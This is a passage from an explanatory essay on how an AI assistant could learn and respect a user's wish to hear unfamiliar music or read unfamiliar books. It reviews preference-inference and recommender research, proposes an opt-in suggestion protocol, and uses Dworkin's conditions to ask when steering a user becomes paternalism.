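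If the average unfamiliar track were worth less than 1.25 to Hanna, instead of 2, the familiar music would be better for her. Moreish music can also be worth more to her. Suppose v rises in step with p, from 2 when p is 0 to 2.8 when p is close to 1. Her utility is then highest at p = 0.5, where it is 6, compared with 5 for music that isn't moreish. A free jazz record with a good tune might be an example.

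The model also treats system 2's preferences as Hanna's actual ones, which is one side of the dispute about her two selves. Infante and colleagues, who deny that people have a rational self inside them, would ask why the four extra folk tracks count as a loss if she enjoys them. And because its quantities stay fixed, the model cannot represent a taste that grows with repeated listening.

### Why more of the same data does not help

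The formula for session length can be rewritten as 1/(1 − q) + 1/(1 − p) − 1, so swapping p and q doesn't change it. Suppose v = 5 and W = 1 for two listeners. The first has q = 0.8 and p = 0.2, so she listens mostly because she wants to. The second has q = 0.2 and p = 0.8, so she listens mostly because she doesn't stop. Both play an average of 5.25 tracks per session, and their session lengths have the same distribution, so no number of sessions would distinguish them. Yet the first gets an average utility of 19.75 per session and the second gets 1.

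A service also cannot assume that a person's longest sessions are her best. With the familiar music in the table, Hanna's expected utility is 1 whether a session lasts three tracks or thirty. In a long session, she probably stayed interested for longer but also kept listening for longer after losing interest, and with these numbers the two effects cancel out.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is much more general. They study inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for working out what someone is trying to achieve from what they do. Such a method has to infer both the person's preferences and the "planner" that turns those preferences into actions, which includes all the person's reasoning, biases and bad habits. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any preferences,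 some planner would produce that behaviour from those preferences. This holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data would not solve the problem.

For a small example, suppose that Hanna always plays whichever available album she has played most often before.

| Account of Hanna | What an album is worth to her | How she chooses | What to suggest |
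|---|---|---|---|
| She likes the familiar | More, the more often she has played it | She takes the album worth most to her | An old favourite |
| She wants novelty but acts from habit | Less, the more often she has played it | She takes the album she has played most | Something she has never played |
| She doesn't mind | The same as any other | She takes the album she has played most | Anything |

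All three accounts predict the same choice from every possible set of albums, so the assistant can't tell them apart by experimenting on her either. If it hides her favourite, for example, all three predict that she will play the runner-up.

Real habits are less rigid, so an assistant might be able to observe Hanna acting outside hers. Suppose she plays jazz on holiday. If habits weaken in new surroundings, this favours the second account. But she may also just like folk at home and jazz on holiday, and the assistant could rule that out only by assuming something about how habits work.

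When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a description of it. The theory that Hanna values whatever she does needs only a very short program, because it adds almost nothing to a description of her behaviour. A realistic account of her, with her curiosity, her tiredness on weeknights and her weakness for fiddle tunes, needs a much longer one. The program for any account also gets hardly any longer if all her preferences are reversed and she is assumed to reliably pick what she likes least.

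This part of their argument is only semi-formal. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and the right account could be the shortest in a contrived language. They also don't conclude that nobody can know what anyone wants. People often agree about who is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as a sign that people share assumptions that go beyond the evidence, which they call normative assumptions. An assistant needs normative assumptions too, and it cannot get them by observing more behaviour.

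Strictly speaking, statements are behaviour too. When Hanna says she wants to hear new music, an assistant has to assume that people's statements roughly describe what they want. This is a modest, everyday assumption, and Khambatta and colleagues relied on it when they trained a model on people's ratings of what they would ideally read. An assistant that works from clicks alone needs a different assumption, usually a stronger one.

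### Folk tonight, jazz next week

One candidate is a specific theory of how people give in to temptation. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, treats each choice as a compromise. System 1 suggests the option it finds most rewarding, and system 2 can overrule it at a cost:

score of an option = system 2's reward − k × (system 1's reward from its favourite − system 1's reward from this option),

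where k measures how hard the person finds it to overrule the impulse. The person picks the option with the highest score.

The paper's example is a choice between a doughnut and a kale smoothie, but the same reasoning applies to folk and jazz. Suppose system 1 gets a reward of 1 from folk and 0 from jazz, system 2 gets −1 from folk and 1 from jazz, and k = 3. Tonight, folk scores −1 and jazz scores 1 − 3 = −2, so Hanna plays folk. When she chooses for next week, suppose the delay multiplies system 2's rewards by 0.99 and system 1's by 0.6. Folk then scores −0.99 and jazz scores 0.99 − 3 × 0.6 = −0.81, so she picks jazz. With these discounts, she will choose folk for tonight and jazz for next week whenever k is between 2 and 3.3. An assistant that accepted the theory could therefore infer her wish from the reversal.

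Peysakhovich tested such inferences on simulated decision-makers moving around a grid that held a doughnut and a smoothie. They found it hard to pass close to the doughnut, so they often took a detour round it to reach the smoothie. A standard method, which assumes that people choose rationally apart from random slips, gave the wrong result that the decision-makers liked doughnuts, because they ate one whenever they started nearby. Methods based on the correct version of the two-system theory showed that only system 1 liked doughnuts.

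In one version, system 1 expects to get its way later, and in the other it expects system 2 to overrule it. But fitting the wrong version sometimes gave the right order of preferences and sometimes failed as badly as the standard method. It is still an open question which version describes real people better, and the methods tested had the advantage of being given the true discount rates.

The students who planned too much variety in their snacks had probably mispredicted what they would want, rather than given in to temptation later. An assistant using the two-system theory would mistake their change of mind for weak will and urge them to eat the snacks they no longer wanted. It would make the same mistake about Hanna if, on Sunday, she asked for jazz because she wrongly expected to be sick of folk by Thursday.

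### Does she come back?

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, system 2 decides whether to open the app, so how often people visit should be a better indicator of utility than how long they stay.

Suppose that W, the value of Hanna's alternatives, varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 2, and that she knows W before she decides. With the other numbers as before, she would open an app full of familiar music only when W was below about 1.11 (41% of days), and one full of unfamiliar music when W was below about 1.90 (94% of days). Counting the days when she stays away, she would average 3.7 familiar tracks a day or 4.9 unfamiliar ones. A service that measured session length would choose the familiar music, and one that measured total listening over a month would choose the unfamiliar.

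*System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses return visits as a sign of utility. It uses temporal point processes, statistical models of when events happen, to separate utility from engagement.

Return visits are a poor signal when people come back for reasons other than considered judgement, such as habit or a notification. Kleinberg and colleagues add that a link shared by a friend can take someone to a service without involving system 2. The problem is worse for a general-purpose assistant, since Hanna will return for train times and help with her tax form whatever music it suggests. If a suggestion works so well that she spends Saturday in a record shop, the assistant will register only that she was away. The signal may also be weak, as it was in Meta's experiment with exploratory videos.

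Kleinberg and colleagues suggest another clue, which is what people do when a service inserts a break. Someone who leaves straight away was probably listening because of moreishness, while someone who still wants the music will carry on. If automatic play lengthens folk sessions much more than jazz sessions, folk is probably more moreish. An assistant could run the test by stopping after every album. But the interpretation depends on the designer's idea of what a break does to people, as the researchers acknowledge. Hanna, for example, might leave because the silence spoiled a pleasant evening.

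### What she plays and how she rates it

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, make use of the difference between choosing something and rating it afterwards. They give each item two qualities. Enrichment is the value that a person gets from it, and temptation is its immediate appeal. Both affect choices and both affect ratings, but in different proportions:

choice score = c × enrichment + (1 − c) × temptation

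rating score = f × enrichment + (1 − f) × temptation.

The crucial assumption is that f is larger than c, because people reflect more when they rate something than when they pick it. Suppose c = 0.25 and f = 0.75, and a folk album scores 7 for choice and 5 for rating, while a jazz album scores 3.5 and 6.5. Solving the two equations for each album gives the folk album an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 8, and the jazz album an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2. The assistant can then infer that Hanna plays folk because it tempts her, but that she gets more from jazz. In practice, the assistant would also have to estimate c and f.

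It doesn't follow that the assistant should suggest the jazz. One of the three researchers once ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia* from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw the film on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do. A suggestion does good only if the person takes it up, and the benefit depends on what she would have done otherwise:

expected enrichment = chance she accepts × enrichment of the suggestion + chance she declines × enrichment of what she does instead.

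Suppose Hanna would otherwise spend the evening on her phone, with an enrichment of 3. If she accepts the jazz one time in ten, suggesting it yields an expected enrichment of 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5. The folk album, which she accepts nine times in ten, yields 3.9. A Malian guitar record with an enrichment of 6 that she accepts half the time yields 4.5, so the assistant should suggest that. Anwar and colleagues prove that picking the item with the highest expected enrichment each time is also the best strategy over a whole series of suggestions, provided the only unknown is which alternative the person will have on a given occasion.

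In their model, a person always takes the option with the highest choice score, so a list of suggestions is only as good as its most tempting item. If the folk album is next to the jazz, Hanna will never play the jazz. Kleinberg and colleagues have a similar result. If each of five suggestions has a 20% chance of appealing to system 1, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The length of the list therefore affects which system's preferences the assistant observes.

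Anwar and colleagues ran their method on 1,000 simulated users and compared it with four simpler ones, which recommended items by enrichment, temptation, ratings or clicks. Their method produced the most enrichment, even when it had to estimate the quantities from past behaviour. Where the alternatives to the service were more tempting and less enriching than the service itself, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings, because it kept users away from those alternatives. A system that follows people's considered opinions may therefore not always serve them better.

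They also used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. The data did not include which films people had been offered and turned down, so the researchers simulated this. They assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone, estimated the other quantities with their own model, and tested the method on simulated viewers built from those estimates. These viewers therefore had to behave according to the model's assumptions, and it is not yet known whether real people do.

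The assumption about ratings is doubtful in Hanna's case. People may rate a difficult record highly because they want to be the kind of person who admires it, and the method would count those ratings as evidence of enrichment. Hanna also has to hear a record before she can rate it, and she skips the ones whose ratings the assistant needs. The assistant could use the ratings of similar listeners instead, but those would come from people who chose to play free jazz.

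### Taking the folk away

People reveal more when they choose which options they will have. Economists call a set of options a menu. In ordinary economic theory, an extra option can do no harm because a person can ignore it. Someone who takes the trouble to remove an option therefore seems to be admitting that it tempts her.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer turned this into a model in 2001. Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, restates it in a form that amounts to:

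value of a menu = highest sum of value and temptation on the menu − highest temptation on the menu.

The person chooses the option with the highest sum, and the subtraction accounts for the effort of resisting temptation. Suppose that for a Sunday journey Hanna values jazz at 5 and folk at 2, and that jazz has a temptation of 0 and folk a temptation of 2.

| Playlist | What she plays | Value of the playlist |
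|---|---|---|
| Jazz only | Jazz | 5 − 0 = 5 |
| Jazz and folk | Jazz | 5 − 2 = 3 |
| Folk only | Folk | 4 − 2 = 2 |

She would play jazz whether or not the playlist included folk, but she would rather leave the folk out because resisting it takes effort. If the temptation of folk were 4 instead of 2, she would give in, and the mixed playlist would be worth no more to her than the folk one. At either level of temptation, she would delete the folk beforehand if she could.

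Deleting folk music is better evidence of a wish than planning jazz for next week. Someone who only expects to be bored with folk has no reason to delete it, since she can simply not play it. Deleting it suggests that she expects to want it and would prefer not to act on that desire, which looks very much like a second-order preference.

However, people remove options for other reasons, such as to free space on a phone. Spotify lets listeners exclude tracks from their taste profile, which is the closest many of them come to choosing a menu, but Hanna might exclude a folk album because her niece played it forty times.

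Ji raises a deeper difficulty, that people may care about the act of choosing as well as the outcome. Someone who wants to be a person who picks jazz over folk can't do so if no folk is available. In one version of Ji's model, the worth of a choice is how far its ideal score exceeds that of the least ideal option available. If Hanna's ideal scores are 5 for jazz and 2 for folk, picking jazz from the mixed playlist is worth 3 to her, and playing it from the jazz-only playlist is worth nothing. She would keep the folk and take pride in resisting it. In another version, choices are compared with the most ideal option instead, so she can feel guilt about choosing folk but never pride in choosing jazz, and she would be glad to have the folk removed. Two people with the same wish can therefore differ on whether to keep the folk.

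Menu choices are also hard to interpret because people may feel proud or guilty about choosing the menu itself. Ji therefore proposes a more direct test. A person who will receive a share of some money picks who divides it. The person can see which candidates chose a fair split over a selfish one when they divided other money earlier. Those earlier divisions don't affect the person's own share, so the person is choosing between the candidates' preferences.

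Something similar might work for music. An assistant could offer Hanna two people's selections, one from a listener who kept choosing jazz over folk and one from a listener who did the opposite, and let her decide which listener should choose her music on Sundays. But she might pick the jazz fan for his expertise without wanting to share his tastes. Ji's game rules out such motives because the person cares only about getting more money.

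### Offering unusual things early

An assistant can also improve its evidence by changing what it offers. Suppose that 90 of every 100 new users prefer popular music and ten prefer something obscure. If the assistant offers only popular music at first, most of the ten will play some of it because they have nothing better to choose, and their records will look like everybody else's. If it starts with a mixture, it will soon see who chooses the obscure music and can offer them more of what they like. The other 90 lose little, because they can ignore the obscure items.

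An assistant should start suggesting unfamiliar things early. Otherwise, users who find nothing they like may leave before it has tried anything else, and those who stay build up a history that wrongly suggests they prefer what is popular.

This approach will find people who would choose an obscure record as soon as they saw it. A lifelong free jazz fan would be easy to spot, but free jazz isn't unfamiliar to her. Hanna would skip the record in the first week, and the assistant would put her down as one of the 90. Early variety is therefore good for discovering people's existing first-order preferences, but bad for discovering a wish to have different ones. The assistant would serve Hanna better by treating her early refusals as weak evidence and leaving some room for further attempts.

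### Letting Hanna decide what counts as a mistake

All these methods require designers to decide which behaviour reflects what a person wants and which is a lapse. Armstrong suggests leaving that decision to the person. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, he models what people want as their revealed preferences, adjusted for bias, and uses their meta-preferences to determine the adjustment. Something counts as a bias only if the person would, at some level, call it one.

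He has two kinds of meta-preference in mind. People may reject something that influences their choices, such as prejudice or worry, or they may want their decisions to have a quality they lack, such as consistency over time. An assistant using this rule would correct for Hanna's folk evenings if she sees them as a rut and leave them alone if she sees them as a well-earned rest, although her listening history is the same in both cases. The rule is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann say is unavoidable, but it has the advantage that its content comes from Hanna.

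People can also have views about when their meta-preferences should apply. Armstrong gives the example of the principle that adding an option shouldn't change one's choice between the others. Most people would accept it, but a polite guest takes the second-largest piece of cake, and adding a larger piece can change which one that is, so the guest would happily make an exception to the principle. Similarly, Hanna might want to hear new music in general but not when she has flu.

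Armstrong admits that he doesn't know how to weigh the levels of preference against each other. For example, someone may want to procrastinate less, but not if it makes them less imaginative. For simplicity, he lets higher-order preferences override lower ones, though the philosophical arguments about desires and values failed to establish that they should. An assistant that followed this rule strictly would let one firm statement from Hanna outweigh years of happy listening.

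An apparent bias may also be a preference that depends on circumstances. In *Preference conditional on circumstances and past preference satisfaction*, Armstrong describes wanting oranges only after a week of eating apples. A person like that has one taste that depends on what came before, not two selves in conflict. Hanna's Sunday requests and Thursday refusals could be similar, since she may like new music when she is rested and folk when she is tired. Armstrong concludes that it is better to assess such preferences over time than at a single moment. He also mentions that a person could have a more general desire for variety and exploration as a meta-preference. An assistant that tracked the day and hour could notice the pattern in Hanna's listening, but the pattern would not show whether she was content with it.

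For that, the assistant would need to know what Hanna endorses, and she knows her own meta-preferences imperfectly. The assistant could also influence the answer through the questions it chooses, even without meaning to. Armstrong suggests relying on data that the system cannot affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. But Hanna mostly played folk in the past year, and if her assistant recommended much of it, then it has already partly shaped that data.

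## How can an assistant ask about the wish and act on it?

Since Hanna's listening history can't show whether she wants more unfamiliar music, her assistant has to ask her. She has already told it twice that she wants things she would never pick for herself, but not how unusual they should be or how many she wants. Experiments from 2026 suggest that a few good questions could supply such details. There is less evidence about what an assistant should do with the answers.

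### Questions that help people describe what they want

Librarians often treat a reader's first request as a rough draft and ask questions to work out what would help, a practice they call the reference interview. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, used a language model to do something similar for social media feeds. Its questions covered the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities, such as tone, that posts should have. The questions came with examples, and people marked each answer as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The model then wrote a detailed specification, which the system used to choose and rank posts from a pool of up to 20,000 on Bluesky.

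The researchers tested this with 400 Americans. Everyone first described a feed without help. Half then had the interview, while the other half wrote a second description with written guidance on the same points. Each person compared the feeds from their two attempts side by side, in random order.

| Second attempt | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
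| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written guidance | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who had the interview liked 50% of the posts in their first feed and 56% of those in their second. Written guidance made no clear difference. The interview often helped by catching something the person had left out. For example, when someone asked for news of "my community", the model asked which region they meant, and the person got local news from northeast Ohio.

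The questions may not explain all of the difference between the groups. The model turned the interview answers into a long specification of which posts should score high, middling or low, whereas people in the other group had only their own text. Some of them might have done just as well if the model had expanded their text in the same way.

The interview could also make the feed too narrow. Many of those who preferred their first feed gave this reason, and one called the second "extremely repetitive". The system scored each post separately, so it couldn't act on a request for balance or variety across the feed. Hanna's wish is also about the whole selection. If her assistant asked which instruments she wanted in her free jazz, and in what mood, her answers could remove the surprise. The assistant would do better to ask how far from her usual taste to go and how often.

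Asking also influences the answer. Participants frequently adopted the model's suggestions, and some pasted them in word for word. Popowski and colleagues conclude that people partly form their preferences during the interview and should be able to revise their answers later. The study lasted one session, so it doesn't show whether people would still want the same feed a month later.

### When people can't say what they want

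Some people would struggle even with the interviewer's first question. For *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed 12 daily users of Chinese content apps. Nine had wanted something different but couldn't say what. One described opening the search bar and staring at it.

Xie and Qi, who work at the social media company Xiaohongshu, built a prototype that offers to change a person's feed before they ask. Once the person has scrolled through about 20 posts, a button appears. Tapping it brings up a summary, such as "Your feed is about 75% food and fashion", with a few options to click, such as more travel, less food or a complete surprise. After at most one follow-up question, the system replaces 20% to 30% of the posts each time the feed refreshes.

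In a laboratory test, 14 people used this prototype and 14 used a chat panel that ran on the same language model but waited for them to type. Over 15 minutes, the first group looked at posts from an average of 7.4 categories and the second at posts from 4.1. Seven people in the second group hadn't opened the chat panel after five minutes, and four of them said they hadn't known what to say. The group that got suggestions felt no less in control than the group with the chat panel.

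The gap in categories exaggerates the benefit, because the prototype puts new categories into the feed whether or not the person cares for them. But people looked at the new posts for longer than the old ones, 4.8 seconds against 2.3, which is a modest sign of interest. The researchers had also filled the feeds with two or three categories themselves, so the summary described the researchers' own choices rather than the participants' habits. Hanna might react differently to a summary of her own reading. She could at least check and respond to a statement like "Nine of the last ten books you finished were crime novels".

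An assistant could go further and guess at her motives. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes screenshots of a person's computer over several days. One model describes what the person did. Another groups descriptions that seem to share a motive or to conflict, and a single action can belong to several groups. The system then looks for patterns across groups from different days. If Hanna had looked up a poetry festival, abandoned a jazz playlist and bought a crime novel at midnight, the system might infer that she wants to broaden her tastes but falls back on crime when she is tired.

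Nine people compared such conclusions with statements from an existing system that mostly recorded facts. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the conclusions 1.17 for revealing something important about themselves, and the existing system's statements −0.37. The conclusions scored slightly lower for accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only nine people, a real loss of accuracy could easily go undetected. In a second test, 12 people rated how well an AI agent's proposed actions met their underlying needs. Actions proposed with the help of such conclusions scored 4.60 out of 7, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task.

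One of the system's mistakes was to label a man's cooking with friends as harmful to his research. He agreed that the two were in tension, but not that this was a problem. The system could just as easily label Hanna's folk evenings as a way of avoiding jazz. Even with more data, it would have to assume which behaviour is the lapse, and Zhao and colleagues point to the risk of paternalism. They also did not test whether the system can detect a wish for the unfamiliar. The safest way to use such a guess is to ask a question, such as "You looked up a poetry festival this month. Would you like some poetry?" Even that seems too small a benefit to justify collecting days of screenshots.

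### Controls that people have to work

People may describe a feed well and still not want to maintain it. In *Bonsai* (2026), El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues gave 15 Bluesky users a tool for building feeds from plain-language descriptions. A language model suggested sources and rules about what to include or limit, and users could edit both at any time. They used the tool for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds.

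Several participants found things they would otherwise have missed. Some also felt freer to like or reply to posts, because doing so no longer changed what they saw. But the feeds took work. Four people put in a lot of effort and thought it worthwhile, five made few changes to a feed they were happy with, and six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. One participant said, "I'm very lazy and I want to be more in control", and hoped to get that control without much effort.

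One of the six asked for new accounts and people nearby, but found the feed overwhelming because every post came from a stranger. A feed about print media and zines suited this person better. This is only one case, but it suggests that Hanna's assistant should mix unfamiliar things with familiar ones. All but one of the participants were academics. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show how much more they discovered than they would have with an ordinary feed.

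A larger experiment tested a much simpler control. In *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023) randomly divided 1,859 active users of the film site MovieLens into three groups for six weeks. One group saw no change. Another got a row of varied films at the top of the home page, and the third got a similar row with a slider that set how varied it was, from 1 to 5. At level 5, each page had one film from each of 24 clusters of similar films.

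People hardly touched the slider. Those whose past ratings covered a wide range of films used it 0.93 times on average, and those with narrower histories 0.67 times. When the researchers asked people for their favourite setting, the average answer was about 3.2, close to the starting position of 3.

Sun and colleagues conclude that people would rather be given variety than adjust it themselves. Their statistical model supports this, but the average satisfaction scores for the two new versions differed by only about 0.05 to 0.11 points on a 5-point scale. The ready-made row was also fixed at level 5, so people may have preferred it for its variety rather than its convenience.

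The results for different kinds of user are hard to interpret because the researchers compared so many outcomes that some differences probably arose by chance. People with narrow histories logged in 8.3 times if they had the slider, against 5.7 in the unchanged group. People with varied histories who had the slider added fewer films to their wish lists. The low use of the slider is the most helpful finding for Hanna's assistant, which should ask her for a setting and apply it without expecting her to keep adjusting it.

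Large services now let people give such instructions in their own words. Spotify's *You're in Control* announced Prompted Playlist, which started as a test with paying subscribers in New Zealand in December 2025. It began expanding beyond New Zealand on 22 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *Spotify hands playlist control back to listeners with AI driven prompts* (2026). Spotify says listeners can ask for only emerging artists or name genres to leave out, so Hanna could ask for no folk. But the feature also draws on her whole listening history, which could make the playlist more familiar than she wants. In tests of assistants with memory, stored preferences similarly outweighed general requests for variety.

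Platformer's *How a new AI tool fixed my single biggest problem with Spotify* is a journalist's account of a playlist that updates itself and leaves more time for listening. That is a real benefit, but not evidence that people hear more unfamiliar music. Spotify's head of personalisation told Platformer that users constantly ask for more control, but the MovieLens users had also shown interest in a slider before the experiment and then barely used it.

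Social platforms also plan to give users more say in what they see. Meta has announced finer control over topics on Threads and Instagram, and Elon Musk has promised that people will be able to adjust their X feed by asking its chatbot, Grok. El Malki and colleagues warn that such features could become "user agency theatre", which gives an impression of control but changes little. Announcements and one satisfied journalist aren't enough to show that the features work. A company could check by comparing what people see before and after a request, and by asking them some weeks later whether they are glad of the change.

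### How much and how far

Even someone who asks for unfamiliar things can have too many. Ayiku, Emebo and Osei (2026), in *Modeling User Exploration Saturation*, define a person as saturated when more exploration no longer brings them any extra benefit:

change in expected benefit / change in exploration ≤ 0.

Suppose an assistant gives Hanna ten suggestions at a time. She is glad of six when none is unfamiliar, seven when two or three are, and five when five are. She reaches saturation at two, because a third unfamiliar suggestion doesn't increase the number she is glad of.

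The researchers looked for this point in old records from MovieLens and the music site Last.fm. They found that the benefit of more varied recommendations soon levelled off or fluctuated, and that people with short histories reached saturation earlier. But the people in these records never saw the recommendations. One of the main measures of benefit was whether a list contained the item the person chose next, so the test favours lists that predict past choices, which are what Hanna wants to get away from.

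The finding about short histories may partly come from the method, which places saturation at the first increase in exploration that brings no improvement and counts a tie as no improvement. If someone's scores fluctuated at random, the method would label them saturated at the first step at least half the time. Short histories give noisier scores and more ties.

*Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) reports a similar pattern, with exploratory film lists doing better only among users with long histories. But a language model simulated all 300 of those users, so the result adds little evidence. The paper's definition of saturation is still useful, as long as benefit is measured by Hanna's own reports.

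The assistant also has to decide how far each suggestion should be from her usual taste. Moribe and Ushiama (2026), in *Beyond Serendipity*, tested a method they call Peer Recommendation, in which a person and a chatbot recommend songs to each other and add the ones the recipient accepts to a shared playlist. Fourteen people each tried three chatbots. One had an invented profile with tastes close to the person's own but different views on neighbouring kinds of music. Another's profile had more distant tastes with some point of contact, such as rhythm or timbre. The third was a plain assistant with no profile.

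| Average score | Close tastes | Distant tastes | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that their interests had widened | 5.21 | 4.64 | 4.43 |
| Found the activity valuable | 5.62 | 4.75 | 4.55 |

Only the chatbot with close tastes did significantly better than the plain assistant. The result for wider interests is fragile because the researchers tested only for an improvement, and it would have missed the usual significance threshold if they had tested for a difference in either direction. The result for value is stronger.

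Participants also disagreed sharply, which the averages don't show. One rated the close chatbot 5, the distant one 7 and the plain one 1, and described deeply enjoying songs from culturally distant genres. Others found the distant chatbot's suggestions tiring. Those who liked to explore complained that the plain chatbot accepted everything they proposed and gave "no pushback". Moribe and Ushiama suggest letting users set the distance themselves.

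For Hanna, this favours starting with something like Malian guitar music and moving on to free jazz if she wants to go further. Swapping recommendations might also suit her if she wants to do some of the exploring herself, since she would have to find songs and argue for them. She should know that the chatbot's tastes are invented. The study measured people's impressions straight after the conversations, so it doesn't show whether anyone kept listening.

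### A protocol for Hanna

Parts of this research support a procedure that Hanna's assistant could follow, though nobody has tested the whole of it.

The assistant tells Hanna that nine of her last ten books were crime novels and that most of her music was folk. It asks whether she wants new things of the kinds she already likes, kinds she doesn't usually choose, some of each, or something else. It then asks how many of its suggestions should be new in that way, and whether she would rather sample widely or return to a few things until she knows them. She asks for two suggestions in ten to be of kinds she doesn't usually choose, and for time to get used to them.

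The experiments on feeds support asking questions and offering options, but these particular questions are a proposal. The assistant saves Hanna's request in her own words, with the date, where she can edit it, so that its memory system doesn't discard it.

Each week the assistant makes ten suggestions and reserves two places for unfamiliar kinds. Meta's experiment with exploratory videos supports reserving places, but the share is a guess. Xie and Qi used 20% to 30% without comparing different amounts, and Meta used much less. Two in ten gives Hanna about eight unfamiliar suggestions a month and leaves the rest as they were.

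Before filling the two places, the assistant checks its past suggestions as well as her history, so that it doesn't keep offering her the same famous guitarist as a new discovery. It comes back to a musician only on purpose, because she asked for time. It might also send the two suggestions on Sunday morning, separately from the more tempting folk albums, though nobody has tried this with real listeners.

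The assistant labels both suggestions and gives its reasons. It might say, "This is outside your usual taste. You asked for unfamiliar kinds of music, and I chose this record because the guitar playing is like that on two folk albums you love." Several Bonsai users wanted to know why a post had appeared, and an earlier user study found that introducing a song can help people appreciate it. It is unclear whether such labels make people more willing to try things, and "outside your usual taste" may put some people off. The assistant should record its reason when it makes the choice, because a language model can easily make up a plausible one afterwards.

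Hanna skips the first record. The assistant counts this against the record, or perhaps against the evening, but hardly at all against her wish. A small calculation shows why. Suppose the assistant is 80% confident that her wish is real. If it is real, she will take up 20% of unfamiliar suggestions, and if it isn't, she will take up 5%. After a refusal,

new odds = old odds × (chance of refusal if the wish is real / chance of refusal if it isn't).

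The odds fall from 4 to 4 × 0.80 / 0.95 ≈ 3.4, so the assistant's confidence drops only from 80% to 77%. If she ignored all eight suggestions in a month, it would drop to about 50%. The assistant would then have good reason to ask her, but not to decide for her, since even someone with a real wish would ignore all eight about one time in six. The rule is a proposal, and the numbers are invented. Real refusals are also not independent, because a busy month could explain all eight.

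After a month, the assistant shows Hanna what it suggested and, as far as it knows, what she tried. It asks which things she was glad of and, separately, whether she wants to continue. It then acts on her answers.

| Hanna's answer | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| She loved the Malian guitar | Uses one place for more of it and the other for something else |
| She liked nothing but wants to continue | Keeps two places and chooses things closer to her tastes |
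| She found the choices too tame | Moves further away, perhaps to free jazz |
| Two a week is too many | Reserves one place |
| She no longer wants this | Stops, and deletes the request |

The differences between participants in the music study support adjusting the distance for each person, and the idea of saturation gives a reason to adjust the amount. The monthly interval is a compromise, because a week is too short for her to get used to anything, and after six months she may have forgotten why the poetry keeps appearing.

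She may also ignore the question. Her assistant could ask once more a week later and, if she still doesn't answer, fill the two places with her usual suggestions again and save the request so she can switch it back on. This would sometimes stop the poetry for people who wanted to continue but were busy, but the alternative is to keep sending it to someone who has stopped replying.

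## When does honouring the wish become paternalism?

Hanna's assistant stops sending her poetry when she no longer replies, although she once asked for it and might end up glad of it. If the assistant kept sending poems, it would be relying less on her request and more on somebody's opinion of what is good for her. At some point that becomes paternalism, and a more exact definition of the term helps to show where.

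### Dworkin's three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an analysis by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin. A helper acts paternalistically towards a person by doing something, or by failing to do it, if:

1. this interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy;
2. the person has not consented to it;
3. the helper does it only because they believe it will be good for the person.

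Other definitions differ mainly over consent. The older, 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* requires the interference to be against the person's will. That is narrower, because people often don't mind things they never agreed to. *Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interference with people's decision-making as well as their liberty, and acts that merely show indifference to their values or preferences.

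The table applies Dworkin's conditions to four situations.

| Situation | Does it interfere? | Is consent missing? | Is it only for her good? | Is it paternalism? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna asked for unfamiliar suggestions | Hardly | No | No, she asked for it | No |
| The assistant inferred that she wants them | Only if it hides or replaces what she asked for | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| She asked earlier but refuses now | Yes, if it overrides the refusal | Yes, unless her earlier consent still counts | Often | Usually, if it overrides her |
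| The developer thinks novelty is good for everyone | Yes, if she can't easily avoid it | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she can't easily avoid it |

Suppose the assistant infers from a search for a poetry festival that Hanna would like some poetry. If it asks her, she loses nothing. But if she requests ten crime novels and it quietly replaces two of them with poetry, it interferes with her decision about what to read. If the inference is correct, the swap might be acceptable under the 2002 definition, since it wouldn't be against her will. Dworkin's version is the safer rule for an assistant because it requires consent, which only the user can give, while a designer can nearly always find some data suggesting that a user wouldn't mind.

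The belief that novelty is good for everyone affects people who never wanted it. Hanna's father is happy with his westerns. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, points out that someone enjoying dinner with friends isn't obliged to wonder whether there are even lovelier friends at another table. Hanna's father has no more reason to wonder about free jazz. One unfamiliar title at the bottom of his list would hardly interfere with him, but a developer that made it impossible to remove would be treating him as a parent treats a child. Suber (1999) uses that comparison to explain the word "paternalism" in *Paternalism*.

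Calling something paternalistic doesn't settle whether it is wrong. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin identifies two arguments that John Stuart Mill makes against interfering with people for their own good. The utilitarian argument supports only a presumption against such interference, and even the argument from the value of free choice permits some paternalism. The presumption might give way when someone is about to drink poison by mistake, but a narrow taste in music isn't nearly as serious or urgent.

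Steering also isn't paternalistic when it isn't meant to help the person. A platform doesn't meet Dworkin's third condition if it shows Hanna unfamiliar videos to collect data or because a sponsor has paid. But she has more reason to object to this than to a volume of poetry chosen to help her.

### Better off by whose judgement?

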